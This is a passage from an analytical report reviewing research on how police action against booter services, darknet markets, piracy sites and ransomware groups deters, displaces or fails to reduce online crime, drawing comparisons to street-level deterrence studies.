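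Randomised trials have tested a related idea, that punishment works if it is swift and certain, even when it is mild. A judge started Hawaii's HOPE programme out of frustration that probationers could fail many drug tests before anything happened, and then go to prison for years. The judge warned probationers at a hearing that every violation would send them to jail almost at once, usually for a few days. Random drug tests made detection likely.

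Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the programme in 2009 with 493 probationers, randomly assigned to HOPE or ordinary probation. After a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been rearrested, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The rates of positive drug tests were 13% and 46%, respectively. The HOPE group spent about half as many days in prison. Few criminal-justice trials have produced differences this large, and other states quickly set up their own versions.

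The US Justice Department then paid for a larger test in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to the HOPE model or ordinary probation, and reported in 2016 that they found no significant overall difference in rearrests. They concluded that the model was unlikely to produce better results or lower costs for most moderate- to high-risk probationers.

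Researchers still dispute why the gains disappeared. The Hawaii results may have depended on the founding judge, who had unusual authority over everyone involved, or on how little the ordinary system there had done about violations. If so, swift punishment helps most where enforcement had been close to absent, and adds little to a system that already works moderately well. That would match the evidence on drug prices, which basic enforcement affects far more than additional enforcement does. The replication is the stronger study because it was three times the size and covered four courts. Anyone designing penalties for a new field should treat the Hawaii figures as the best case.

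### Warnings to computer intruders

The closest experimental test of deterrence online comes from David Maimon and colleagues, who reported two trials in 2014. They connected computers at an American university to the internet solely for intruders to break into. When an intruder got in, the computer either showed a banner warning that unauthorised access was illegal and could lead to prosecution, or showed no banner, at random. The first trial used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

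The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but commit a smaller or more cautious version of the offence. The effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with more bandwidth, as Becker's model would predict, since those computers are more valuable to an intruder.

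A shorter intrusion can do as much harm as a longer one, since copying a password file takes seconds. The trials also had no equivalent of the Jersey City rings, so the researchers could not tell whether an intruder who left early had stopped or had broken into a machine elsewhere. The banner was a weak threat because the machine's owner did not know who the intruder was, and the intruder could probably guess that. The result shows roughly what a generic warning can achieve on its own, which is some caution but no drop in the number of intrusions.

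### What carries over to offences online

Much of what kept offenders in place in Jersey City has no counterpart on the internet. A dealer there risked a beating by moving to another corner, but a vendor who moves to another darknet market usually has to pay a fee at most. The operator of an illegal website can rent a server abroad about as easily as one at home. Evidence that crime seldom moves a block or two is therefore a poor guide to whether it will move to a new web address. Property thieves in Bogotá are a better guide because they had a lasting motive and many similar targets, and could move with almost no difficulty.

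Familiarity matters online too. Offenders in Jersey City were reluctant to leave the customers who knew them, and the online equivalents are a seller's ratings, a site's regular visitors and practice with a particular tool. This may partly explain why the booters that came back after the December 2022 seizures had lost most of their visitors. An enforcement operation should displace more crime when offenders can take more of these advantages with them.

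Online, too, an operation can deter offenders it doesn't target if they are unsure how far it reaches. This effect may be wider than on the street, because offenders can't see which services the police have infiltrated. But the Philadelphia trial suggests that a risk doesn't deter offenders who don't know about it, so police who work online have to advertise their presence, through notices on seized sites or search adverts aimed at booter customers.

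Authorities can use focused deterrence only when they know whom to warn. A regulator can contact a hosting company, payment processor or registered AI firm, follow up, and tell its competitors what happened. Until investigators identify an anonymous operator, the nearest equivalent is the warning banner, which has had modest results.

Researchers can't look for displaced crime in the streets around a website, but they can count the traces that some online markets leave as a whole, such as the worldwide volume of denial-of-service attacks. Getting a comparable view of all of Bogotá required crime records for 136,984 streets.

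## Measuring online activity before and after website takedowns

Much of what researchers know about the worldwide volume of denial-of-service attacks comes from decoys. Many booters use reflection. They send a small request to a badly configured machine and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs servers that look like such machines but never pass the traffic on. Booters find these servers when they scan the internet for machines to exploit. Each time a booter tries to attack through them, the Centre records the time and the victim's address, but not who ordered the attack.

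A count like this covers many booters, including some the police don't know about, so customers who move from a closed site to a new one still add to the total. An AI model run on private hardware leaves no comparable trace. The effects of enforcement are therefore unusually easy to measure for booters.

### How an interrupted time series works

Nobody can close booters at random for half of the world, so researchers compare the attacks after an event with a forecast. They fit a model to the earlier trend and the usual seasonal pattern, and measure how far the later counts fall below it. This is an interrupted time series. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, applied the method to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, their model is:

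log(expected attacks) = constant + b × week + effect of the month + d × I

I is 1 in weeks an event may have affected and 0 in all others. The trend, b, was 0.010, so attacks were growing by about 1% a week. For the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, d was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, there were about 32% fewer attacks than the trend and season predicted.

The result depends on the assumptions that the earlier pattern would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Collier and colleagues also first found the periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, then matched them to events in the news. About a dozen arrests, court cases and closures took place in those three years, so a dip with some other cause had a fair chance of falling near one of them. They acknowledge that factors they did not know about may have caused the dips.

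### Arrests, seizures and a closed forum

The model produced five significant dips.

| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking forum HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged operators | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
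| US court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The evidence that enforcement caused the largest of these falls is among the weakest. Other criminal sentences had no measurable effect, and the size of the fall did not depend on the length of the sentence. In a second study, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), the same team suspected that large booters had gone offline around the time of the Mirai case for unrelated reasons.

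Arrests had little effect on attacks. The 2021 study counted 45 arrests in five campaigns, and the three campaigns that produced 38 of them had no measurable effect. The Webstresser arrests were an exception, but the later estimate is that they reduced attacks worldwide by about a quarter for only two weeks. Meanwhile, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police who had led the operation. Even the short worldwide fall may have been due more to reduced supply than to fear of arrest, because many smaller booters had been reselling Webstresser's capacity. Operators outside the United States and Europe told interviewers that they felt fairly safe. Others assumed that the people who got caught had made mistakes that they themselves would avoid.

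Closing the HackForums section removed the place where booters advertised and customers compared them. Some users moved to a new forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018, and later imitators failed. But an international operation against booter customers in December 2016, which led to 34 arrests, also fell within the 13 weeks, so closing the HackForums section may not explain the whole effect.

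The December 2018 seizure disrupted the few people who manage the servers that both large and small booters depend on. Several then quit, and one told the researchers that the risk no longer justified such tedious work. Before the operation, three large booters had shared the market with many small ones. The FBI closed two of the three, and the third ended up with about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

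From that month, the attack totals that booters publish on their own websites grew, while the number of attacks the decoys recorded stayed flat. Collier and colleagues think the booters were switching from reflection to botnets, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect. This would be displacement to another method, and the team would have missed it if they had used only one source.

Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) studied the same seizure in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and found less benefit. Requests to the machines that booters exploit fell sharply, in one case to less than a quarter of their earlier level. But the study found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of victims. At least one booter was back within three days, on a domain registered six months earlier and left unused.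 The exploited machines stayed online throughout, and Kopp and colleagues concluded that seizing booters' websites does not help victims.

Collier and colleagues object that the four months of data used by Kopp and colleagues are too few to account for seasonal changes. The two groups also counted different attacks. Most of the fall that Collier and colleagues saw was in attacks using the internet protocol LDAP, while the strictest victim count by Kopp and colleagues covered only large attacks using NTP. Both results could therefore be right, in which case the seizure mainly stopped small attacks on home connections.

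### Adverts aimed at new customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK aged 16 to 24 searched for booters. The adverts, which cost a few thousand pounds, warned that the attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American addresses, setting both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the slope of the trend was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for America. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on Britain stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts stopped, and then began to grow again.

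Comparing Britain with the United States is a stronger design than a forecast alone, because anything that affected both countries would have changed both lines. It does not rule out causes specific to Britain. A British court passed the vDOS sentence in the table above in the same month that the adverts began, and attacks on Britain fell by 20% over the next three weeks. Such a short effect could explain how the plateau started, but probably not why it lasted for more than six months.

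During the British advert campaign, attacks stopped growing but did not fall, perhaps because the adverts reached only newcomers, as existing customers already have a booter and no longer search for one. Booters depend on newcomers, since most customers are young, buy a few attacks and lose interest. This turnover would also explain why the effect did not last, because the next group of teenagers never saw the warning. Vu and colleagues cite later research that found mixed short-term effects from similar adverts in other European countries, so the British campaign may be the best case.

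### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

Vu and colleagues had much better data for the next large operation because they worked with the police. They tested booters every week beforehand and ranked them by size. The police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page hosted by the researchers, who logged 20.7 million requests to it. Similarweb, a web analytics company, supplied estimates of traffic to 94 domains. The researchers had some reason to want the operation to succeed because they helped to plan it, but most of their findings are unfavourable to it.

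They measured attacks in four ways from July 2021 to June 2023. Two networks of decoys, Hopscotch and AmpPot, recorded reflection attacks. Netscout, a network security company, shared customer alerts, which also cover attacks that do not use reflection. Every Monday, the team also recorded the running attack totals that 207 booters published on their websites. Booters have an incentive to inflate these figures, but Collier and colleagues tested earlier totals and found little sign of invented numbers among the largest sites.

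The first wave, in December 2022, took about half of the working booters offline. Of the 48 seized booters, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. Most kept the old name and changed only the ending of the address. Operators wiped their logs, asked customers to register again and extended subscriptions to make up for the lost time, but the revived sites had 80–90% less traffic than the originals.

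In the second wave, on 5 May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new domain and reopening, a step the operators controlled, fell from eight hours to two. The share of seized domains with a US registrar fell from 88% to 69%, a small case of displacement to another jurisdiction. None of the data series on attacks showed a significant fall.

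The first wave of takedowns probably drove out the least committed operators, so the second mostly hit people who had already decided to carry on. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators, or that driving out the rest would take more waves. The two largest booters (DDoS-for-hire services), which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves.

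The NCA also tried to make customers suspicious by setting up fake booters before the first wave. People who registered on them saw a warning, and officers visited a few at home. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months. On 30 December 2022 they had a third as many visits as all the seized and revived first-wave sites combined, but within about a week hardly anybody was using them. The NCA disclosed the scheme in March 2023. Its longer-term effect depends on how many people now suspect that a new booter might belong to the police, which nobody has measured directly.

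HackForums users wrote about risk differently after the seizures. Five years earlier, they had mostly written about how little skill British police had. Now more of them thought arrest was likely, and the claim that booting is legal was much less common. Messages in the Telegram channels of the seized booters fell from about 1,000 a week to 300. Two operators announced they were giving up and offered their domains or code for sale, or looked for freelance programming work. The forum evidence is weaker than the rest, because HackForums had banned booter adverts in 2016 and NCA officers wrote some of the posts that started the discussion. People may also change what they write when they know the police are reading.

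### The Christmas problem

Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20–40% for six weeks after the first wave of takedowns. Police tend to act just before Christmas because school holidays bring more gaming and more attacks. That timing makes the effect of a takedown hard to separate from seasonal changes, so the team also estimated how attacks changed around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

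The last three columns of the table show the coefficients of their models converted into percentages, and n.s. means not statistically significant. UDP and TCP are two standard ways of sending data over the internet. Reflection attacks use UDP.

| Series | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | First wave, adjusted | Christmas 2021, adjusted | Second wave, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
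| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% | +27% (n.s.) |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (n.s.) | −33% (n.s.) |
| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% (n.s.) | −20% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (n.s.) | 0% (n.s.) |

The TCP row shows why the adjustment matters. TCP attacks fell by a fifth in the raw figures, but the trend and season account for almost all of the fall. In the Hopscotch and Netscout UDP series, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did after the first wave. The model's data also covered only two winters, so its estimate of a normal Christmas is rough. Collier and colleagues had estimated that attacks were about 10% higher in December than in January, which makes a normal winter even harder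 to define.

Comparisons with Christmas 2021 suggest that the takedown had some effect of its own. All four sources recorded a significant fall after the first wave, but only two did at Christmas 2021. The Netscout alerts fell for both UDP and TCP attacks that Christmas, whereas in December 2022 only UDP attacks, the kind that customers most often buy from booters, fell significantly. Vu and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the effect of the takedown. It seems most likely that the effect was real but smaller than 20–40%.

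The effect of the second wave is also less certain than "no significant effect" suggests. AmpPot's 95% interval runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. The other series either suggest an effect near zero or are too noisy to help.

### Fewer visitors, as many attacks

By February 2023 attacks had recovered, and in the Hopscotch series they had passed their earlier level, but traffic to the revived booters never recovered. If customers had stopped visiting, either other people were ordering the attacks or the same people were ordering them in another way.

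Part of the explanation is that the traffic data covered only the seized sites, their successors and the NCA's decoys. A customer who moved to a new booter, or to one the police had left alone, dropped out of the traffic figures but stayed in the attack figures. Many customers knew of other booters, since a quarter of the addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other. The booters' own totals support this explanation, because the recovery came from new small booters, none of which won a large share of the market. The two largest kept growing at about their previous rate and did not absorb the closed sites' customers, unlike the surviving large booter in 2018.

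Visits are also a poor measure of attacks. Some customers order through chat channels, and resellers send automated requests without opening the website. One user, probably a reseller, apparently didn't notice that the police had seized a booter and kept sending it requests for three-hour attacks. If a small number of heavy users order most of the attacks, a site could lose most of its visitors but a much smaller share of its business.

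The attack series can measure the net effect because it counts attacks regardless of who sells them. Hopscotch recorded about 20,000 fewer attacks a week for six weeks, or at most 120,000 in total, and Christmas accounts for part of that drop. Later attacks offset this reduction only if they exceed the number that would have occurred without the takedowns. But the series cannot distinguish whether attacks recovered because old operators reopened, new ones replaced them or customers learned to attack without them.

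### The 2026 operations

Police have continued the campaign under the name Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters and arrested three administrators in France and Germany, according to the National Crime Agency. The next large action came in April 2026. *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports Europol's account that 21 countries took part, police made four arrests, carried out 25 searches and took down 53 domains, and more than 75,000 identified users received a warning by email or letter. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) adds that police obtained databases with more than three million user accounts.

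Warnings on this scale are new. They reach existing customers, whom the British search adverts probably missed, and tell each person that the police know about them, which makes them more like the focused deterrence used against gangs than a general advert. They still covered only about one account in 40, although many accounts may be duplicates or abandoned. The U.S. Justice Department described new search adverts alongside the seizures in an April 2026 press release, so the operation combined most of the methods that had worked for a while in earlier years.

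Europol's figures measure police activity, and no study has yet reported what happened to attack volumes afterwards. In September 2026 American authorities seized NightmareStresser, a large booter that advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that they had already seized one of its domains in 2022, and cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users. One case is weak evidence about the market as a whole, but it is discouraging that a booter could stay in business for almost four years after losing a domain.

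### Blocking one piracy site or 53

Research on film and television piracy fills part of the gap, because it follows individual users. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2019), Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang studied all three rounds of blocking. They used records of a panel of internet users' online activity to compare people who had visited the blocked sites with people who had not, since the blocks hardly affected the second group.

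*Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier summary of the research, reports that blocking The Pirate Bay, then the dominant piracy site, had only a small effect on total piracy and none on paid legal streaming. Blocking 19 sites significantly reduced piracy and increased legal streaming. After 53 sites were blocked, the affected users pirated less and used legal subscription sites 7–12% more.

The usual explanation is that searching takes effort. Somebody who knows three pirate sites and loses one will use the other two, but somebody who loses all three has to find a new site, learn to use it and decide whether to trust it, so a subscription may seem easier. If so, blocking sites one at a time over several years could achieve almost nothing, while blocking the same number at once could change behaviour.

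The booter seizures of December 2022 fell between these cases. Police closed 48 sites at once but left the two largest in business, so customers who knew either one didn't need to search for a replacement. Film pirates can switch to a paid streaming service, but booter customers have no legal substitute, because no lawful service will knock an opponent out of an online game. Enforcement against an unlawful AI service would be closer to the piracy case if a lawful service does most of what its customers want, and closer to the booter case if they came for something no lawful provider will sell.

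People who use pirate sites differ from people who don't, and the piracy comparison works only if both groups would have changed their habits in the same way without the blocks. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2020), the researchers counted only paid subscription sites as legal use and followed users for three months after each block. The 2022 booter seizures lost their measurable effect on attacks within half that time, but nobody knows whether the effect of the piracy blocks lasted longer than three months.

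## Following darknet traders after their market closes

Researchers can learn more about who is behind a recovery from darknet markets than from counts of attacks, because darknet traders leave records that carry over from one market to the next. Researchers have used these records to follow individual traders after a closure and, in many cases though not all, to distinguish displacement from replacement.

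### Payment records, names and keys

Bitcoin, the usual currency of the early markets, records every payment in a public ledger, which shows the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses, but no names. One person can hold any number of addresses, so an analyst has to work out which ones belong together. Suppose someone who holds 4 bitcoins at one address and 2.5 at another pays a bill of 5. The payment has to draw on both addresses, which suggests that they have the same owner. Bitcoin software also sends the change from a payment to a new address, which the analyst can often recognise and add to the group. To learn which group belongs to a market, investigators trade there and watch where their money goes.

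Vendors can also be traced by name. Many use the same username on every market and publish a PGP key, which customers use to encrypt messages that only the vendor can read. The same key on two markets is strong evidence of a single seller, because an impostor who copied it could not read the orders.

### The most active users move within days

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) tracks Bitcoin payments on 31 markets between June 2011 and July 2019. Of the 24 markets that closed, police raided nine, the operators of 12 disappeared with their users' money (an exit scam), and the operators of three shut them down by choice. Total trade fell after each closure but recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases.

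These recovery times come from a stock-trading indicator that compares moving averages. It detects when trade starts to rise again after a fall, but does not estimate what trade would have been without the closure. Trade was growing for most of the period, so it may have returned to its earlier level and still been lower than it would otherwise have been.

The team also found that, five days after a closure, the number of users trading on another market was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to trade. The median user who moved had exchanged $263 with the closed market, compared with $74 for the median user who did not. Closures therefore drove away many casual users but little of the money, much as the seized booters lost their visitors while attacks recovered.

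About two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same market, usually one of the largest or one that already shared many users with the closed market. Users had reason to follow each other without anyone organising it, because buyers want many sellers and sellers want many buyers. ElBahrawy and colleagues did not compare police raids with exit scams, so their results don't show whether traders react differently when a closure might lead to their own arrest.

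### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 police used these predictable moves to set a trap. AlphaBay, then the largest market, went offline in early July because the FBI had seized its servers and police had arrested its alleged administrator, Alexandre Cazes, in Thailand. According to the US Attorney General, it had more than 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers. The FBI said nothing at first, and many users assumed an exit scam. So many of them tried to join a smaller rival, Hansa, that it temporarily stopped accepting new accounts.

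Dutch police were already running Hansa. They had copied its servers after the arrest of its administrators in Germany, and had switched off the encryption of personal messages to read buyers' postal addresses. On 20 July they closed the market and announced that they had controlled it for 27 days. Unlike the fake booters that British police set up later, Hansa was a working market with real sellers. The Next Web reported that police arrested about a dozen of its top dealers soon afterwards and later confronted 37 Dutch buyers about their purchases.

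Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied where the vendors went next. They collected data from the forum of Dream Market, which became the leading market after the operation. New registrations there rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers took all 220 vendors who registered in July and August and looked them up on Grams, a search engine that linked darknet accounts by username and PGP key.

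| Earlier record of the new vendors | Share of the 220 |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% |
| None | 40% |

Of the 131 vendors with an earlier record, 66% had kept both their name and their key. Another 20% had changed only the key, 8% only the name, and 6% both. Some who changed both could still be identified, for example because they registered the new key with an old email address.

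Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that AlphaBay's closure had the usual result, with vendors moving and carrying on, but that Hansa's did not. Around 22 July, the number of arrivals from Hansa stopped growing while the number of vendors with no record rose. The researchers infer that many of these apparent newcomers were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities because police might know who they were.

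The timing fits, but the evidence is only suggestive. About 86 of the 220 vendors moved without changing anything, so the claim that few did so holds for Hansa but not for the operation as a whole. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its vendors would have turned up anyway. The study doesn't report how many vendors without a record joined Dream Market in an ordinary month. If all 89 vendors without a record were experienced, all the arrivals were displaced. If all 89 were beginners, two-fifths of the arrivals were new entrants, some of whom may have been replacements.

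*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, using Bitcoin payments from 2011 to 2021. It classified users as buyers or sellers by how much and how often they sent and received money. After Operation Bayonet, the number of buyers fell but quickly recovered. The number of sellers active on several markets at once fell by 97% and stayed low until the data ended. These sellers had been the best paid, and their trade had connected the markets to one another. By 2019 buyers had fully restored their own connections between markets.

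Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues conclude that buyers, more than sellers, keep the trade resilient, which fits the theory of replacement. They are less clear about how many sellers were lost. They write in one passage that the number of sellers did not recover, and in another that it did for every group except sellers active on several markets. Total trade still grew overall, with fluctuations, so the remaining sellers and any newcomers evidently met the demand.

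### What a vendor loses by starting again

Darknet buyers cannot inspect the goods or take a dishonest vendor to court, so they have to rely on earlier customers' reviews. A vendor who takes a new name and key loses those reviews and may also lose the regular customers who knew where to find him. Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare this to a restaurant with a Michelin star that moves to another city and changes its name and phone number.

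The loss works like the set-up cost in the drug market model described earlier. Suppose a vendor earns $500 a week under an established name but only $100 a week while he builds up a new one. If that takes ten weeks, changing names costs him $4,000, even if the new market charges nothing to join. A vendor who expects police to seize that market within ten weeks may decide not to join it.

*The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* (Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, 2022) cites research that darknet buyers care more about a vendor's trustworthiness than about price, and that a good reputation is worth more after a police operation. Reputation can also save vendors money. One vendor told the researchers that after a leading market accepted him, almost every other market waived the deposit it demanded from new sellers.

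Markets benefit from making reputations portable because this helps them recruit vendors from closed rivals. Ouellet and colleagues report that after an earlier crackdown, markets widely adopted systems to verify that a new arrival was the vendor he claimed to be. An ordinary takedown therefore does a vendor little harm, because he can prove who he is and continue. Infiltration harms him more because his proof of identity may also be evidence against him. Only vendors worried enough to give up their names suffer this harm, and they suffer it once.

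The same researchers examined what happened when police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest markets, on 11 January 2021. They collected listings of stolen data, such as bank accounts and forged documents, from 17 markets every week for about 12 weeks. They tracked 979 vendor names and drew a link from one market to another if any vendor from the first began listing on the second. Of 272 possible links, 95 appeared in the month before the seizure and 122 in the month after.

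Vendors mostly followed routes others had already taken. The pattern of movement in one month predicted the pattern in the next, both before and after the seizure. Ouellet and colleagues had expected vendors to rely more on these routes under pressure, but the relationship was, if anything, weaker after the seizure (a coefficient of 0.34, compared with 0.67 before). The police operation did not break up the network, and vendors became more spread out.

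This is weaker evidence of displacement than it may appear, because the links don't distinguish vendors who opened a second shop from those who abandoned the first, and the study did not measure sales. The researchers also missed some of DarkMarket's listings in the three weeks before it closed. But the second shops still matter. One vendor said he already had several "backup storefronts" where his customers could find him. If so, he would hardly have to move when one market was seized.

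### Publicity, sentences and warnings

An operation that displaces most traders might still deter some people who read about it. Ladegaard (2018), in *We know where you are, what you are doing*, tested this with ten months of daily trade data from two large markets. Trade rose after periods of heavy media coverage of police work, after the conviction of a market's founder, and again after his life sentence.

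Coverage may have advertised the markets to people who had never heard of them. People could also learn little from the founder's sentence about the risk to an ordinary vendor, and even less about the risk to a buyer. Darknet trade was growing overall in those years, so the rise does not prove that publicity increased sales, but it makes a strong deterrent effect unlikely. As with the sentences that left booter attacks unchanged, the rise suggests that severely punishing one person does little to deter others who think they will not be caught.

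Bradley and Stringhini, in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches on Dark Net Markets*, compared how users of two Reddit forums reacted to Operation Bayonet and to Operation Hyperion, a campaign of warnings in late 2016. Police in several countries wrote to, telephoned or visited suspected buyers and vendors during Hyperion. Swedish police said they had spoken to 3,000 people. Forum activity fell slightly in the week of the operation, and the researchers found only 116 relevant posts in the following months. Most contributors thought the warnings had no serious consequences, and some took them as a sign that police could not make arrests.

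Operation Bayonet caused much more alarm. Posts rose from 10,122 to 15,523 in the week when the FBI's role became public. While users still suspected an exit scam, they mostly complained about lost money, and only nine of 132 comments on the subject were from users who said they would stop trading or take a break. After they learned that police were involved, they worried more about the data police now held. Even then, about 85% of the comments that stated a choice were from users who said they would carry on, though some intended to buy only from vendors they already trusted.

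The share who said they would stop or pause roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%, but remained small. Neither figure measures behaviour, because forum users may not be traders and people who have decided to quit may not announce it. The more useful finding is that, after Bayonet, some users reassured others by pointing to Hyperion, in which police had held people's data for years and then only sent warnings. When police don't follow up on a warning, people can take the next one less seriously. The 75,000 warnings that police sent to booter users in April 2026 carry this risk.

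### Closures in 2025 and 2026

Recent closures have followed the earlier pattern. In June 2025 police closed Archetyp, which Europol said had more than 600,000 users (Lahousse 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*). Many of its users moved to Abacus, which had its best month ever, with $6.3 million in sales, according to *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Abacus disappeared in July, probably in an exit scam. Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* quotes TRM Labs' explanation that the operator of Abacus had seen what happened to Archetyp and left before police came for him. Another market, TorZon, then grew, according to *From fentanyl to fraud on chain activity highlights illicit market evolution*, a summary of research by the tracing company Chainalysis.

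If TRM Labs is right, one police operation removed two market leaders, the second by deterring its operator. The trade continued, however, and darknet markets received almost $2.6 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports TRM Labs' estimate that such payments grew by about 20% that year. They might have grown faster without the closures, but nobody has estimated by how much.

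Some of the trade has moved to smaller venues. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found fraudsters buying from specialist shops and Telegram channels, where no single seizure can reach them all. Gibson (2026), in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises*, describes a similar scattering of hacking forums, but adds that Russian-speaking users have struggled to replace the relationships they had built on two forums, XSS and RAMP. Without such relationships, traders find it harder to know whom to trust.

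Police have begun to pursue traders after their markets close. In November 2026 Europol announced the results of Operation TorNado, in which police in 14 countries arrested 354 vendors and buyers over 18 months. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the suspects had used five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp. Moving to a new market does not protect a trader from this kind of investigation, because police work from records of the old one. But even if all 354 had used Archetyp, they would be only about one in 1,700 of its users. Large vendors probably face a higher risk of arrest.

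### How far missed identities bias the estimates

When a vendor moves under a new name and researchers miss the connection, he appears in the data as one person who quit and another who started. This makes estimates of displacement too low and estimates of quitting and replacement too high. False matches have the opposite effect. For example, scammers sometimes copy the name of a respected vendor, and a study that matches vendors by name alone will count them as that vendor.

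Dream Market gives a rough idea of the size of the error. The DarkMarket study's method, searching for identical usernames, would have missed about 18 of the 131 vendors whom Grams connected to an earlier account, as well as any experienced sellers among the 89 without a record. Between 60% and 100% of the new vendors had come from other markets, depending on how many of those 89 were experienced.

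Payment records have a similar weakness. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, says that tracing companies report only what they establish with more than 99% accuracy, so they miss many real connections. A user who opens a new wallet after a closure will often look like one who quit. The gap between movers and quitters in the study by ElBahrawy and colleagues may also be partly an artefact, because analysts have more chances to recognise someone on the next market if that person makes many payments.

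Payments in currencies other than Bitcoin are a larger gap in the data. Monero conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount, and it accounted for as much as three-quarters of sales on Abacus, according to CyberInsider's *Largest Western darknet market Abacus vanishes in suspected exit scam*. A study limited to Bitcoin would miss most of that trade, and would count a vendor who switched to Monero as having stopped.

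These errors are probably largest just after the operations that alarm traders most, because that is when traders have the best reason to change names, wallets and currencies. Comparisons of before and after therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of such operations. The 97% fall in sellers active on several markets is an example, since a seller who opened a separate wallet for each market would have dropped out of that group even if they kept all their customers. Total trade is less affected, because a payment to a known market is counted no matter who made it, as long as it is in a traceable currency. The quick recovery of total trade up to 2019 is therefore a more reliable finding than any estimate of how many traders moved, quit or took over from others.

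## What ransomware groups did after police action

When a victim refuses to pay, many ransomware groups name it on a public website called a leak site. Researchers can use these sites to see when a group is active and when it stops posting. The lists leave out many victims who pay, since a group usually names a victim only after negotiations fail.

### Twenty-nine actions against ransomware groups

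*What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,250 victims that 134 groups listed between December 2019 and March 2024. It covered five types of action: arresting members, imposing sanctions on named people, freezing cryptocurrency, releasing free tools that unlock victims' files (decryptors) and taking down leak sites. The researchers searched Google for each type of action against each group, 670 searches in all, and checked the results against sanctions lists, an industry map of the ransomware trade and interviews with 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts. They found 29 actions, a few of them by security companies or activists.

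Meurs and colleagues recorded a group as having stopped if it listed no new victims after an action, continued if it listed any, and rebranded if the same people came back under another name. In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or rebranded before anyone acted.

| Action | Group had already gone | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak site taken down, alone or with other measures | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
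| Arrests only | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decryptor only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All actions | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Five of the seven stops followed the takedown of a leak site. This would have surprised most of the experts, nine of whom expected takedowns to be mainly symbolic. Arrests and sanctions often came too late because investigators need time to identify people. Governments sanctioned members of the group Babuk more than two years after it listed its last victim.

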